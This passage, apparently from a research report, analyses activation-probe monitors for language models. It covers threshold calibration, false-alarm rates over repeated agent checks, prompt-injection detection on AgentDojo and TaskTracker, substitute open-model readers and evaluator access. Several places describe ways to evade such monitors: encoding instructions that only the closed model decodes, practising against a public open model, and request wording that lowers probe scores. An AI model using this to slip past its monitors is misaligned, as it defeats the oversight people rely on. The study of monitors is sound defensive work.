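The last-token probe failed differently. Its threshold should have kept false alarms below 10%, but it raised 14 in 75 test cases. A result this bad would have had about a 0.2% chance of occurring if the test cases had been like those used to set the threshold. The model and the probe were the same, and both sets of cases came from the same benchmark. If an error rate can almost double under those conditions, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to a different model with different users.

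#### Setting a threshold takes many harmless cases

For the browser agent, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold, which was too few. To be confident at level 1 − δ that a threshold keeps the false positive rate at or below α, a researcher needs at least

m = ln δ / ln(1 − α)

harmless cases. The reasoning is simple. If the true false positive rate were above α, the chance that m independent harmless cases all stayed below the threshold would be less than (1 − α)^m, and the formula makes this no larger than δ. The next table gives the minimum for 95% confidence.

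| False positive limit | Harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.009% | about 33,000 |

With the minimum number of harmless cases, the threshold has to be the highest score among them, and a threshold that strict may miss most attacks. More cases allow a lower threshold. The cases also have to be independent and resemble the traffic the monitor will run on. A large developer can easily collect 33,000 harmless conversations from its own service. An outsider can collect as many from public datasets, but they may not resemble that service's traffic.

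#### Repeated checks

An agent may pass through the monitor at every step, and each check is another opportunity for a false alarm. If a harmless run has n checks with false positive rate p, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each check has a 5% false positive rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task is 23% for 5 checks, 40% for 10 and 64% for 20. At the Gemini probe's false positive rate of 0.7%, a harmless task with 100 checks would trigger an alarm about half the time. Checks within one task are usually related, which lowers the chance of a false alarm, but the rate per task cannot be below the rate per check. A false positive rate measured on single prompts is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent's user would be interrupted.

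#### Choosing the wrong probe

Selecting the probe with the highest AUC can produce a worse alarm. In an exploratory experiment on refusals, Gao trained a probe to rank well only at false positive rates up to 10%. The AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit the probe caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. The result is suggestive at best, because Gao had already seen the test results and a similar attempt at the 5% limit made detection much worse.

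The study has other limits. The AgentDojo test used one small model, one layer and one type of attack, and its 38 positive cases fell short of Gao's planned minimum of 40. Treating ten attempts as one case makes false alarms more likely than in a service that runs each task once. Gao does not conclude that activation monitors fail in general. For high-stakes messages, adding activations to a text classifier raised the share caught at the 5% limit from 38% to 64%. The evidence from the four tasks supports the view that activations contain useful information, and in two of them that they improve on the text-based comparison, but it did not establish a working alarm for any of the four.

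### An open model as a substitute reader

An outsider who cannot read a closed model's activations can copy the conversation into an open model and read that model's activations instead. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest a version of this, in which a stable and possibly smaller model does the detecting while another model serves the user. They proposed it to avoid retraining the probe every time the main model is fine-tuned, and they did not test it, but the same arrangement would work with a closed main model.

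Whether an open model can screen documents for a closed model depends on what the monitor should detect. The presence of an injected instruction in a document doesn't depend on which model reads it. If an open model's activations reveal the instruction, the alarm is valid for any assistant about to receive the document. TaskTracker's results already apply to this use, and the relevant figure would be the AUC of 0.934 on Microsoft's private test set.

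Using an open model to read the text works much less well when the question is about the closed model itself. The open model's activations depend on its own weights, so they show how it processes the text, not whether the closed model intends to follow an instruction, believes its own answer or has a hidden goal. An attacker could also write an instruction in a code that the closed model can decode and the open model cannot.

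The score also depends on what the reader is told to do. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' test with recorded ChatGPT conversations, a more insistent request to ignore instructions lowered Mixtral's scores to the level of clean documents. Anyone using a substitute reader would therefore have to settle the wording of this request before setting a threshold.

Gao's experiments include something close to a direct comparison. In three of the tasks, the text-based baseline for the probe included forecasts by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which read the same text and estimated what the monitored model would do.

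| Task | Monitored model | AUC, text features with Qwen's forecasts | AUC, model's own activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Llama-3.2 3B | 0.899 | 0.934 |
| AgentDojo | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.786 | 0.803 |
| Browser agent | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.850 | 0.874 |

The model's own activations gave slightly better forecasts each time, but adding them to the text-based method clearly helped only for refusals. This is encouraging for outsiders, although the forecasts came from the second model's stated probabilities rather than a probe on its activations. The second model also had 14B parameters and made forecasts for models half its size or smaller, whereas an open model monitoring a frontier assistant would usually be the weaker of the two.

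In principle, the transcript could be enough. A model's activations are a fixed function of its weights and the text it has processed, so, as Gao points out, they contain no information beyond the full text for a reader with unlimited ability. Real readers are far less capable, and the argument also requires the full text, which closed services usually don't provide. They tend to keep their system prompts private and return at most a summary of the model's reasoning.

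Using a substitute reader also removes much of the computational advantage that makes probes attractive, because the open model has to process every conversation. It helps attackers too, since they can download the same open model and practise against it without the operator noticing.

### Tests that need the developer's help

If a developer runs an outsider's test on its own model, the two sides must agree on the threshold before the developer sees the results, or the test will not convince anyone else. Gao's procedure would suit such a test because it fixes the model, layer and threshold in advance and records a hash of the threshold file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. It also uses the test set only once and keeps failed runs in the record.

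Google and OpenAI each develop both open and closed models, so either could run a useful experiment without giving outsiders access to its closed model. The company would train probes on one open and one closed model, using the same method and texts, and publish the layers used, the error rates and the test texts. The results would be evidence on claims 2, 3 and 5, and other researchers could repeat the open-model half. Google DeepMind's tests on Gemma and Gemini were close to this, but they used different data and tasks.

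Outside evaluators may soon be able to run more of these tests. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded third-party evaluators, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to match the commitment. Later that month, six American technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. Neither role automatically includes access to activations. An evaluator can work inside a company and still see only prompts, answers and internal documents, so whether they can run these tests depends on the terms of their access.

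The access an evaluator needs depends on the claim being tested. To compare layers or move a probe between models, the evaluator needs the activations, or permission to have the developer run code on them. Checking error rates requires only the monitor's score for each conversation, its threshold and a sample of real traffic. The UK institute's testers of GPT-5.6 had part of this access because they could see the classifiers' labels.

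Even with real traffic, an evaluator could not measure the miss rate by reading conversations at random. In the example above, the probe let through 993,000 prompts, of which about 9 were missed attacks. A random sample of 10,000 of those prompts would have less than a 10% chance of containing any of them. Inserting several hundred known attacks into the traffic and counting how many raise an alarm is more practical. The result would apply only to attacks of the kinds inserted, so the evaluator should include some that the monitor's developers have not seen.
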